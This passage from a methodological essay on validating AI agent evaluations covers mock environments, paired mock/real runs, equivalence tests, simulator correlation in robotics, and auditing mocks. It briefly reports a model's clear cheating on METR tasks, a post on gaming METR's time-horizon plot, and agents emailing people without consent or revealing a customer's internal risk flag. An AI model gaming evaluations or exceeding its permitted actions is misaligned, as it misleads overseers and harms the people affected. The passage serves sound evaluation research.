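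Splitting the same token budget across several attempts can also lower scores. When McFadyen and colleagues divided 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts at each FrontierMath problem, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse than with one long attempt, even though only one of the ten had to succeed.

### The balance of gains and losses

Clean data, patient customers, forgiving tools and missing defences can all make a test easier than the real task. The effects of elicitation and of real conditions can go into one sum:

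field score = measured score + gain from better elicitation − loss from harder real conditions

Suppose the refund agent passes 40% of a difficult set of cases in a mock shop, and a better scaffold raises this to 55%. In the real shop, customers misremember order numbers, payment calls time out and records contradict each other, which costs the improved agent 25 points:

40% + 15 − 25 = 30%

The 40% was not a lower bound on capability, because the loss was larger than the gain. The substitution error, which is the loss minus the gain, was +10 points.

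The sum is exact only if the evaluator measures the gain in the mock shop and the loss with the better scaffold, because a scaffold can change how much real conditions lower the score. For example, the plain scaffold might lose 25 points because it never retries a failed call, while the better one retries and loses only 10. The field score would then be 40 + 15 − 10 = 45%, so the 40% would be a floor. An evaluator who measured the loss with the plain scaffold would instead calculate 40 + 15 − 25 = 30% and wrongly conclude that the 40% was not a floor.

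An agent can also do better in real work than on the test, if the real work is easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on one set of safety tests do not represent average use, because OpenAI built the tests around requests that its existing models handled badly. A company that tests an agent only on its hardest tickets would underestimate the agent for the same reason.

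Researchers have measured gains far more often than losses. One of the few direct estimates of a loss comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who found a 14-point difference between an agent's results with the most favourable simulated customer and its results with people, but this covers only one agent. METR's evidence for its upper-bound reading is less direct. METR points out that agents could solve many hour-long coding challenges while making catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It also cites its own study from early 2025, in which AI tools gave experienced software developers little or no productivity benefit. These examples involve older models and different tasks from the benchmarks, so they make a loss likely but don't establish its size.

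A model's score on familiar types of task is also a poor lower bound on its capability at unfamiliar ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's public documentation describes many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. A developer could therefore train a model on similar tasks and raise its time horizon without improving the model as much on other tasks. This possibility doesn't show that any particular score is inflated.

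Evaluators can reduce the loss of validity by building the real system's difficulties into the substitute. When AISI had models look for weaknesses in its own systems, it used a staging environment with the same detection systems and defences as the live one. A success there is better evidence about the live system than a success on a network without defenders.

### What a model could do and what it usually does

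The lower-bound argument is much stronger for claims about what a model could do under the best setup than for claims about ordinary use. The first kind of claim can specify its conditions, and if the test matches them, there is no need to discount the result for differences between the two. For example, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on networks without defenders, but this does not undermine AISI's conclusion, which covers only weakly defended networks.

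OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra has reached its Critical level of cyber capability also describes what the model could do. OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The statement doesn't include a success rate for ordinary users, who may lack those tools and have to work within OpenAI's safeguards.

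AISI claims that a score is a lower bound if performance was still rising when the evaluation stopped. Summaries can easily omit this condition. The Decoder, for example, reported the work under a headline about standard benchmarks systematically underestimating what agents can do. AISI's experiments support this for tests with tight budgets, but they did not compare test scores with field performance.

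If a success was not genuine, it may not support even a claim about what the model could do. METR counted clear cases of cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Much of the older advice on elicitation was meant for claims of this kind. METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement. Evaluators first give the model the best scaffold and tools available. They then fix problems on a development set of tasks before running a separate test set. How they treat a failure on the test set depends on its cause:

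| Cause | METR's example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix for all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix may harm other tasks | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains |

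If the score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have tuned the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

Under METR's guidelines, a website that detects and blocks the agent is a bug in the task, so evaluators can remove the block or count the run as a success. That is reasonable for finding out what the model could do, since a determined user might get past the block, but not for predicting ordinary use. METR also says evaluators should not lower the total score by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun. This guards against a developer hiding a dangerous capability, but the score can then overestimate performance in ordinary use. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation.

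### Safety thresholds and purchases

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has to add protections. If evaluators underestimate a model, the developer may release something dangerous without those protections, while an overestimate leads to unnecessary restrictions that prevent some useful work. An overestimate is the greater risk for a company buying an agent, because the company may pay for a system that fails its customers.

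One simple rule is to add protections when

p × cost of missing the danger > (1 − p) × cost of unnecessary protections

where p is the probability that the model is past the threshold. If missing the danger would cost 20 times as much as unnecessary protections, the developer should add them whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A buyer who would lose as much from a bad purchase as from a missed opportunity should buy only if success is more likely than not.

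The same score can therefore justify caution in both the developer's decision about safety and the buyer's decision about whether to purchase. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, better elicitation would add 15 points, and real conditions would remove 25. If the safety threshold is 50% on the test, the developer should add protections because outsiders could reach 55%. If the buyer needs 35% in the field to break even, it should decline because it can expect only 30% with better elicitation. With the plain scaffold, it might get only 15% if real conditions removed the same 25 points.

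A safety margin allows for capability gains that evaluators didn't find. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protections start below the capability level considered dangerous. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try to improve the model.

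In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR's margin also had to cover future models. METR extrapolated past trends to a high-end time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured value, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. With a margin that large, ordinary measurement errors mattered little. For example, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the measured time horizon only to 3 hours 28 minutes.

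METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this assurance independently. METR also counted the gap between benchmarks and the real world as a reason to think the risk was low. The gap is a weaker basis for a safety decision than the margin, because nobody has measured the gap well and better models or scaffolds could narrow it.

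Developers sometimes choose scoring rules that guard against underestimating a model. OpenAI counts refusals as successes on some tests of dangerous capabilities, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. In other cases developers accept results from a weaker setup. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" version, which uses extra compute for parallel reasoning, because it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies.

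The right margin also depends on who might misuse the model. According to AISI's protocol, malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to compute. The margin needs to be larger for a group that can pay for 100 million tokens per attempt than for a beginner with a chat window, even though both use the same model.

### Errors from several substitutes

Most evaluations use several substitutes at once, and their errors can cancel. Suppose polite simulated customers raise the refund agent's score by 14 points, an overly strict mock tool lowers it by 8, and a plain scaffold lowers it by 6. The total error is zero for this agent, but a model that handles error messages well might lose only 2 points to the strict tool, and its score would be 6 points too high.

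Errors in the same direction accumulate, but the total can differ from the sum of the separate errors. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of mock cases. Real customers would cause 15% of those successes to fail, and real tools would independently cause 10% to fail. The field score would be 80% × 0.85 × 0.90 = 61.2%, so the mock score would be 18.8 points too high. Measuring each effect separately and adding them would give an error of 12 + 8 = 20 points.

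The sum can be much further off when one substitute hides a problem with another. Suppose simulated customers always know their order numbers, and the mock shop lets the agent search by name, which the real shop doesn't. Testing each substitution separately would find no error, because the agent can look up real customers by name in the mock shop, and simulated customers can give their order numbers in the real shop. But when a real customer who has lost the number contacts the real shop, the agent can't find the order.

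Caban proposes a different way to combine problems, in which validity is at most the product of three parts:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(grading)

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, less than 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. The model assumes that distortions at one stage never offset those at another. That makes sense if validity means how much of a score reflects the intended capability, since two unrelated distortions can leave the average correct while making the score less informative. But Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a proven theorem. None of the five benchmark configurations he examined had enough published data to estimate the grading term, so he could not calculate the product for any of them.

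Caban also warns that the formula is too optimistic when the stages share a bias, for instance because they use models from the same provider. Shared bias also increases the uncertainty in a total of signed errors. If an evaluator knows each of three errors to within 5 points, the total is uncertain by about 9 points when the errors are independent, but by 15 when they all move together. They might move together because one language model simulates the customer, generates the tool replies and grades the result.

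## Comparing substitute and real runs

An evaluator who can run an agent on the real service even a hundred times can pair those runs with runs on the substitute to measure the total error directly, instead of estimating each error separately. The paired runs can also show whether the substitute is close enough for a particular purpose, and the evaluator can use them to correct scores from tasks that the agent has attempted only on the substitute.

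### A hundred paired tasks

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how far the mock shop overstates the refund agent's success. The comparison could go like this:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the full set, without favouring those that are easy to run live.
2. Give the mock and the real service the same orders, customers and permissions at the start of each task.
3. Run the agent once on each, with the same scaffold and token budget, and choose at random which run comes first.
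4. Grade both runs with the same grader, without revealing which is which.
5. Count how often the two outcomes match.

Say the agent completes 60 tasks on the mock and 48 on the real service. The substitution error is then +12 points, but the two totals are not enough to show how precise that figure is. For that, the evaluator needs the pairs:

| | Passed on the real service | Failed on the real service |
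|---|---|---|
| Passed on the mock | 44 | 16 |
| Failed on the mock | 4 | 36 |

The error comes entirely from the 20 tasks with different outcomes. Count a pair as +1 if the agent passed only on the mock, −1 if it passed only on the real service, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.12, and the variance is

share of pairs that disagree − error² = 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856

The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance between samples, is √(0.1856 ÷ 100), or about 4.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4 to 20 points. The mock very probably overstates the agent's performance, but by how much is still uncertain.

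With 100 tasks for the mock and a different 100 for the real service, the standard error would have been about 7 points and the interval would have run from −2 to 26. Pairing helps because a task that is hard with one tends to be hard with both, so much of the random variation from task selection cancels out.

The exact McNemar test gives another check. If the mock made no difference on average, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. With 20 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then occur only about 1.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.012).

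Some disagreements would occur even with a perfect mock. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, two runs of that task will have different outcomes half the time. Running the agent twice on the real service measures how often this happens. If those two runs disagree on 8 tasks in 100, a perfect mock would also disagree with the real service on about 8. These chance disagreements should split roughly evenly between tasks passed only on the mock and tasks passed only on the real service, so they widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

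A poor grader can hide a difference between two runs even if it treats both alike. Gurram used pairs of runs to measure what happens when an agent's first tool call contains one plausible but wrong argument, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose by 22.0 points when a program checked the calls and answers, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models graded the same pairs. The panel's reference texts described the tasks without giving the correct answers, so it often failed to distinguish a right temperature from a wrong one. A grader with the same weakness could make a mock appear to have almost no substitution error.

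### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

Suppose the evaluator had run only 25 pairs, with the same proportions: 15 passes on the mock and 12 on the real service, with four pairs passing only on the mock and one only on the real service. The estimated error would still be +12 points, but the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 29, so the mock could be overstating success by almost 30 points. The McNemar test would give p = 0.375, and the evaluator might treat this non-significant result as proof that the mock is as good as the real service. Under that rule, a bad mock passes more easily when the evaluator does fewer real runs.

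An equivalence test requires evidence that the mock's error is acceptably small. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable error, and then runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, one test checks whether the data rule out an error of +10 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an error of −10 or less. The mock passes only if the data rule out both. If each test allows a 5% chance of a false pass, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the error lies entirely between −10 and +10.

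In the example with 100 pairs, the 90% interval runs from about 5 to 19 points, so the mock fails. A better mock, with disagreements split 6 to 4, would have an error of +2 points and an interval from about −3 to 7, so it would pass.

The margin, or the difference allowed between mock and real success rates, should depend on the decision. If a shop needs a 50% success rate, it could accept an error of 25 points when the mock run gives 80%, but not an error of 10 points when it gives 55%. Evaluators should set the margin before they see the results, because any mock will pass if the margin is wide enough.

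Equivalence tests often need more runs than evaluators expect. If a mock had no error on average but disagreed with the real service on 20% of tasks, the evaluator would need about 170 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and nearly 700 with a 5-point margin. With very large samples, a mock can pass the equivalence test even though its results differ significantly from the real service's. For example, an error of 3 points, measured to within 2, is distinguishable from zero but well inside a 10-point margin.

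### Correcting many mock runs with a few real ones

A mock that fails an equivalence test can still be useful. Suppose the agent also attempts 1,000 other tasks on the mock alone and passes 62% of them. The evaluator can subtract the error measured on the paired tasks:

corrected estimate = 62% − 12 = 50%

This is slightly higher than the 48% from the real runs alone because the correction adjusts for the difficulty of the paired tasks, which seem to have been a little harder than average. On the mock, the agent passed 60% of the paired tasks and 62% of the others.

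The standard error of the corrected estimate combines the uncertainty in the correction (4.3 points) with that in the 1,000 mock runs (1.5 points):

√(4.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.6 points

The 100 real runs alone give a standard error of 5.0 points, and it would take about 119 real runs to bring that down to 4.6. The 1,000 extra mock runs therefore reduce the error about as much as 19 more real runs would. Using them saves money only if a real run costs more than about 50 times as much as a mock run, or if the evaluator has already done the mock runs for another reason. Adding more mock runs would barely reduce the error further, because the uncertainty in the correction would remain.

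How much the correction helps depends on how well the paired outcomes agree. In each row of this table, the agent passes 60 of the paired tasks on the mock and 48 on the real service, so the correction is always 12 points:

| Passed only on the mock | Passed only on the real service | Correlation of paired outcomes | Standard error after correction | Real runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
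| 12 | 0 | 0.78 | 3.6 points | 193 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.62 | 4.6 points | 119 |
| 26 | 14 | 0.21 | 6.4 points | 61 |

In the last row, the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the mock. The correction can help only if the differences between paired outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. When mock and real outcomes vary about equally, the correlation between them must be above roughly 0.5 to meet this condition.

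#### SureSim

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Their version, SureSim, gives intervals that remain valid with small samples. They tested it on two robot policies, which are trained models that turn camera images into movements. The scores include partial credit, for example when the robot grasps an object but fails to release it in the right place.

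Researchers tested how well a robot policy trained only to pick up a tomato would handle other objects. They paired real and simulated results for 60 objects, averaging each real result over five starting positions and each simulated result over 100 positions close to those five. The correlation between the paired results was about 0.7. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 points to about 16, which saved over 25% of the hardware trials otherwise needed for the same precision.

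The researchers had trained the other policy, the general-purpose π0, further on seven objects. With four possible starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of hardware trials. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the 2,100 extra simulations gave no benefit.

The robot nearly always succeeded from the other three positions, with an average real score of 98.3%, and the simulator did not predict the few real failures. Subtracting the simulated scores from the real ones raised the variance from 0.014 to 0.029. The fourth position was harder both in reality and in the simulator, which is probably why including it produced a useful correlation. Without that position, the average simulated score was only about 5 points too low, so a simulator can have a fairly small substitution error and still be useless for this kind of correction.

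The method also assumes that the paired tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. Badithela and colleagues could not fully ensure this because they had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the extra simulated objects from an existing online collection. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 82.0% in simulation on the paired objects and 77.2% on the extra ones. The correction therefore gives an estimate of about 78%, although the real trials averaged 82.5%. The gap could be due to chance, but if the extra objects were harder, the 78% applies to a different set of tasks.

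### Agreement across models

Evaluators who use a mock to compare models need to know whether it ranks them correctly. Two common measures are the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely mock and real scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. Both range from −1 to 1. Neither can detect a constant bias, because adding 20 points to every mock score would leave both unchanged.

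Rank correlation also treats a trivial mistake and a serious one alike. Suppose four models have these scores on the real service and on two mocks:

| | Real service | Mock X | Mock Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Model B | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Model D | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Each mock puts one pair of models in the wrong order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.8. But Mock X swaps A and B, which are only 2 points apart on the real service, while Mock Y ranks C above B, even though B scores 18 points higher.

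Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that takes the size of such mistakes into account. They call it mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Here Rᵢ is the real score of model i, and N is the number of models. The formula finds the worst ranking mistake involving each model and averages the results. For Mock X, it gives (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1 point. For Mock Y, it gives (0 + 18 + 18 + 0) ÷ 4 = 9 points.

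A simulator can have a perfect MMRV of zero and still give badly wrong scores. Li, Hsu and colleagues' own simulator, SIMPLER, did this on a task in which a robot had to open a drawer:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Substitution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 60.1% | −21.4 |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 70.4% | 46.3% | −24.1 |
| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 29.6% | −22.3 |
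| RT-2-X | 33.3% | 15.7% | −17.6 |
| Octo-Base | 14.8% | 0.9% | −13.9 |
| RT-1, start of training | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The Pearson correlation was 0.983. Someone using the substitute results to choose among these policies would have picked the best one, but would have wrongly rejected it if they needed a policy that opens the drawer at least 75% of the time. The real results come from 27 attempts per policy, except in the last row, where the operators stopped after two attempts because the policy might have damaged the robot. A few lucky or unlucky attempts could have changed the order of some neighbouring policies, so the perfect ranking is less certain than it looks.

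SIMPLER ranked the policies correctly on both the drawer task and a task in which a different robot put an aubergine in a basket, but its scores were too low on the first and too high on the second. It underestimated Octo-Base by about 14 points on the drawer task and overestimated it by about 20 on the aubergine task, so an evaluator could not correct SIMPLER's scores by adding the same number of points to all of them.

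### Paired tests in robotics

Robotics researchers have compared substitute and real runs more often than researchers who test software agents have. SIMPLER, an influential early example, put photographs of real backgrounds behind simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements accurately. It compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 episodes. For six policies on three kinds of task, the average correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 5.6 points.

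SIMPLER also correctly predicted a real-world weakness in Octo-Base. In the simulator, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, so the researchers tested this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up a can fell from 29.3% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. A simulator can therefore help developers find problems even when its absolute scores are wrong.

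*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's results don't correlate strongly with real results for more recent policies. SIMPLER also can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's moving wrist, as most general-purpose policies now do. PolaRiS instead turns a short video of a real room into a 3D scene in which the simulated robot can move and look around.

Jain and colleagues tested five policies in six real environments and in simulated copies of them, with 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per policy in each environment. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any environment was 0.81. With only five policies, a single correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The high correlation in all six environments is more reassuring, though the same five policies produced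 all six results.

These correlations also depended on changing the policies before testing them. Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Training for too long lowered the correlation again.

The paper also compares PolaRiS with Libero, a popular simulated benchmark. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, although some worked well in the real world and others worked badly. When a substitute is this easy, its scores are too close together to rank systems reliably, however many times evaluators run it.

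#### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators are video models. They are given an image of the scene and the robot's next action, and generate what the camera would record afterwards. This makes them similar to mock tools in which a language model generates each reply.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies this way. Each run started from the opening camera images of a real trial, and GPT-4o scored the 4,186 generated runs from the video. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on a real-world leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.970. The agreement improved with more runs.

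This is strong evidence that RoboWorld can rank those eight policies, but it doesn't show that individual simulated runs match individual real ones, which a correction like SureSim's requires. RoboWorld's scores also measure progress rather than success rates. The judge gives up to five points and counts progress made before the video goes wrong, for instance because an object disappears.

The judge can also introduce error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of only 77%. If the judge makes similar mistakes for every policy, the ranking can still be right even though the scores are wrong.

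Video models tend to be too generous to policies that fail often. In *ProWorld*'s comparison of 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between real and simulated success, with this fitted line:

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in the simulator, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. Adding examples of failure to the training data reduced the overestimate for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a likely cause of the overestimate, which is that video models often show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. That study used a physics simulator as its reference, not real robots. Language models that simulate APIs make a similar mistake when they accept calls that the real service would reject.

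A high correlation can also come from a test that is easier than it seems. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. But the video model received the actions recorded in the real sessions, so the policies never had to react to what it generated. If a robot tried a second grasp because its first had missed, the second attempt would already be in the recording. The result is good evidence that the model can predict the outcome of a series of actions, but weaker evidence that it can replace a real robot during a test.

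### What carries over to software agents

The statistical methods work unchanged for software agents, and so does replacing one part of the setup at a time. When Jain and colleagues gave a policy simulated images but had it move a real arm, its performance fell by about 25%. It did not fall with real images and simulated movements, so the images were the main problem. An evaluator of the refund agent could try simulated customers with the real shop and real customers with the mock shop, although this would miss errors that arise only when both are real.

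Averaging many simulated runs for each real one, as Badithela and colleagues do, should also help. Software agents behave differently from run to run, so a single mock run is a noisy prediction of the result on the real service. An average of ten mock runs is a better prediction and requires no extra real runs.

The obstacles to real runs differ between robots and software. Real robot tests need hardware and someone to supervise the test and reset the scene. Real software tests are often cheap to run, but they can change customer data or break a site's rules. For tools that only read information, such as a weather service or a search engine, an evaluator may be able to run hundreds of paired substitute and real runs at little cost.

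Software tasks can be harder to reset than physical ones. An operator can put a tomato back on the table, but the shop's payment system may keep a permanent record of a refund, so a second attempt at the same case would start from a different state. Evaluators can avoid this by creating matching test accounts, one for each run. They should also repeat some of the paired substitute and real runs whenever the service changes, because a correction measured before an update may no longer be right.

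Errors in mock software may also be less independent than the formulas assume. If the mock shop doesn't enforce its return deadline, it may produce a false success on every late return. Suppose 12 of the 16 tasks that the agent passes only on the mock are late returns. The error then depends heavily on how many late returns are in the sample, and the interval of 4 to 20 points is probably too narrow. One solution is to calculate the interval by resampling groups of similar tasks instead of single tasks.

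The evaluator could add the missing deadline to the mock, but would then need new paired tasks to measure the remaining error, because a mock will look unusually accurate on the tasks its builders used to repair it.

PolaRiS's extra training is harder to copy because outsiders often can't retrain a commercial model. A model retrained on the mock is also not exactly the one customers will use. It might learn the mock's quirks, which would raise its score without making it better at real refunds.

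Agreement between substitute and real runs measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. SIMPLER tracked real performance well for the policies of 2024 but not for later ones, and the same could happen to a mock shop when a new model starts using tools in ways the shop's builders never tested. An evaluator who can afford only one new set of paired runs should therefore usually use the newest model for it.

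## Auditing and reporting a substitute that cannot be compared

Paired runs need a real service that the agent can use safely and legally, and sometimes there isn't one. Evaluators can't let an agent attack a working hospital's network, for example. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an agent that emails clients of a fictional small investment firm in Hong Kong. In one run, the agent emailed 220 fictional contacts, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent to marketing on record. Voroshilov invented the firm and its contacts because sending those emails to real people could have been a criminal offence.

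Live customer data prevented Laskar and colleagues from comparing their mock tools with the real ones. In their benchmark of 281 mock tools, a language model receives the tool's format, the agent's call, the invented customer's situation and the conversation so far, then writes the tool's reply. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-5.5 attempt 1,800 scenarios and kept 500 that it completed. This filter removes scenarios that a broken mock makes impossible, but not those that a lenient mock makes too easy, since GPT-5.5 would complete them.

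An evaluator who has no real runs to compare with can still learn a good deal about failures. If an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund but never called the refund tool, it has failed however crude the mock is. Successes depend more on the mock, because the real service might have rejected a call that the mock accepted. The evaluator has to look for such faults in the mock itself.

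### Four faults that produced no error messages

Voroshilov's agent could search the firm's contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails. It had to email quarterly results to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. A simulated manager then complained that too few people had received the email, to test whether the agent would start contacting people it shouldn't. During pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults in the simulated tools.

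If the agent wrote a search in a form the sandbox didn't recognise, the sandbox returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent concluded that nobody matched and had no reason to rephrase the search. An evaluator reading the results might have blamed the agent for missing eligible clients, or praised it for contacting so few people.

If the agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored that filter and returned the entire database. The agent could then treat the full database as the filtered list and email people it had tried to exclude. In the results, this mistake would look like a decision to ignore the rules.

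The portfolio tool returned the same plausible figures for every client, so an agent that looked up the wrong client saw nothing odd and could not correct itself. This fault would also tend to raise the agent's score, because the figures in its email would match the expected ones even when it had looked up the wrong client.

The last fault was that the sandbox stored records in the order a script had generated them, so a broad search returned the fifty contacts who best met the conditions. People outside the permitted group never appeared, so the agent could not email them however much the manager complained, and it would have seemed perfectly obedient.

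The ordering fault didn't cause any test to fail, and Voroshilov found it only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. In the final experiment, an agent with only a vague job description contacted people outside the permitted group in 13 of 15 runs.

Evaluators are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a good result, so faults that make the agent look more capable can go unnoticed for longer. In a capability test, Voroshilov's question becomes how the mock might be helping the agent succeed.

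The analysis had faults too. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. The analysis also counted emails as sent when a safeguard had blocked them, which reversed the result of a comparison between safeguards. Voroshilov now runs a script of 15 checks before each experiment, but some errors remain in the paper. Its abstract reports violations in 2 of 15 runs for a condition where its results table reports 4. It also reports that 94% of the 220 recipients had no demonstrable consent, although the count is 131, which is 60%.

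Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about its safeguards. The account of the faults is easier to trust, because reporting them is unlikely to attract clients and others can check the published code and logs.

### How to audit a mock

These faults suggest five checks that an evaluator can make without running the agent on the real service:

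| Check | Example for the refund agent | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Send malformed and unusual calls | Misspell "order_number" in a search | Every order comes back |
| Check the records after each change | File a return, then read the order again | The order still shows as delivered |
| Replay logged real calls | Send the mock a refund request that the shop once rejected | The mock accepts it |
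| Inject errors and delays | Make the payment go through but lose the confirmation | The agent pays twice and still passes |
| Have a person attempt the tasks | Give a staff member only the agent's tools and instructions | The person can't find a necessary address |

A substitute should respond to a malformed call as the real service would, which isn't always with an error. Some real search tools ignore fields they don't recognise, and a mock of such a tool should do the same. The auditor therefore needs documentation, old logs or someone who knows the service well. Valid calls need checking too. Looking up two clients with different portfolios would have exposed Voroshilov's identical figures, and searching for one known person from each group would have shown that some were unreachable.

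The auditor should check the records by reading them both through the agent's tools and directly in the database. A rejected refund should leave both the customer's balance and the score unchanged. Checking the score also tests the grader, which might count an attempted refund as a completed one, as Voroshilov's analysis did with blocked emails.

Logs of real calls may exist even when new runs on the real service are impossible. Laskar and colleagues designed their mocks' replies to match the formats and execution records of their company's production tools. An evaluator with such records could set some aside and test the finished mock against them. In the earlier replay of calls to the workplace app Lark, the simulator built only from documentation agreed with the real server on just 58% of calls. However, logs contain the calls that staff or older software made, and a new model may make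 different ones.

Zhang and colleagues propose reporting how often an agent gets back to useful work within one, three, five and ten steps of an injected error. They have not yet measured this.

A person attempting the tasks can discover that the instructions are incomplete. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes tested a refund agent. In one run, the agent had to refer a customer with an internal risk flag to a supervisor, but couldn't find the supervisor's address in the policy. It asked the customer for the address twice and eventually told them about the flag. Revealing the flag was the agent's mistake either way, but failing to reach the supervisor was its mistake only if the address was available somewhere in its tools. A person with the same tools could soon check this, but it should be someone who doesn't already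 know the address, as an experienced employee might.

Auditors should also read some of the agent's transcripts, because the simulated customer can go wrong in ways these checks miss. The two institutes had people review 10% of their runs. In a flight-booking task, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated customer replied with an invented confirmation number and flight times. Giving the simulated customer more information about its role mostly stopped it from inventing details. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated customer started behaving like the assistant.

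The review also tested the automatic grader. In Singapore's runs, it agreed with people on 99.3% of the criteria but on only 91.7% of whole runs, because each run had several criteria on which they could differ. In one disagreement, an agent had to summarise software issues without repeating any secrets in them. The agent read only the issue titles, so it never saw the secrets. The grader counted this as safe handling, while the human reviewer said that the agent's ability to remove secrets had not been tested.

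### Running several substitutes

An audit finds faults that someone thought to look for. A sensitivity analysis varies the substitute and measures how much the score changes. The Singapore and Korean institutes did this by designing 12 tasks together and then building separate setups.

In Singapore's setup, the tools were mocks or local installations, and the agent exchanged messages directly with a simulated user. Korea used local installations and some live services, and its agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Each institute ran the same three models ten times on each task. Adding up their published counts gives these shares of fully correct runs:

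| | Singapore's setup | Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 56% |
| Model B | 66% | 51% |
| Model C | 57% | 47% |

Model B led clearly in Singapore's setup but came second in Korea's. Its 15-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce, though Model A led it in Korea by only six runs out of 120. Singapore's figures exclude 17 runs that reached a length limit. Counting those as failures would lower Model B's score there to 63% and leave the order unchanged.

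The setups differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show what caused the drop. Still, Model B's scores of 66% and 51% are 15 points apart, so, apart from chance, at least one of them must differ from its field performance by more than 7 points.

A small spread is much weaker evidence, because substitutes can share an error:

score on mock i = field performance + shared error + mock i's own error

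When an evaluator compares two mocks, the shared error cancels out, so the spread reflects only the errors that differ.

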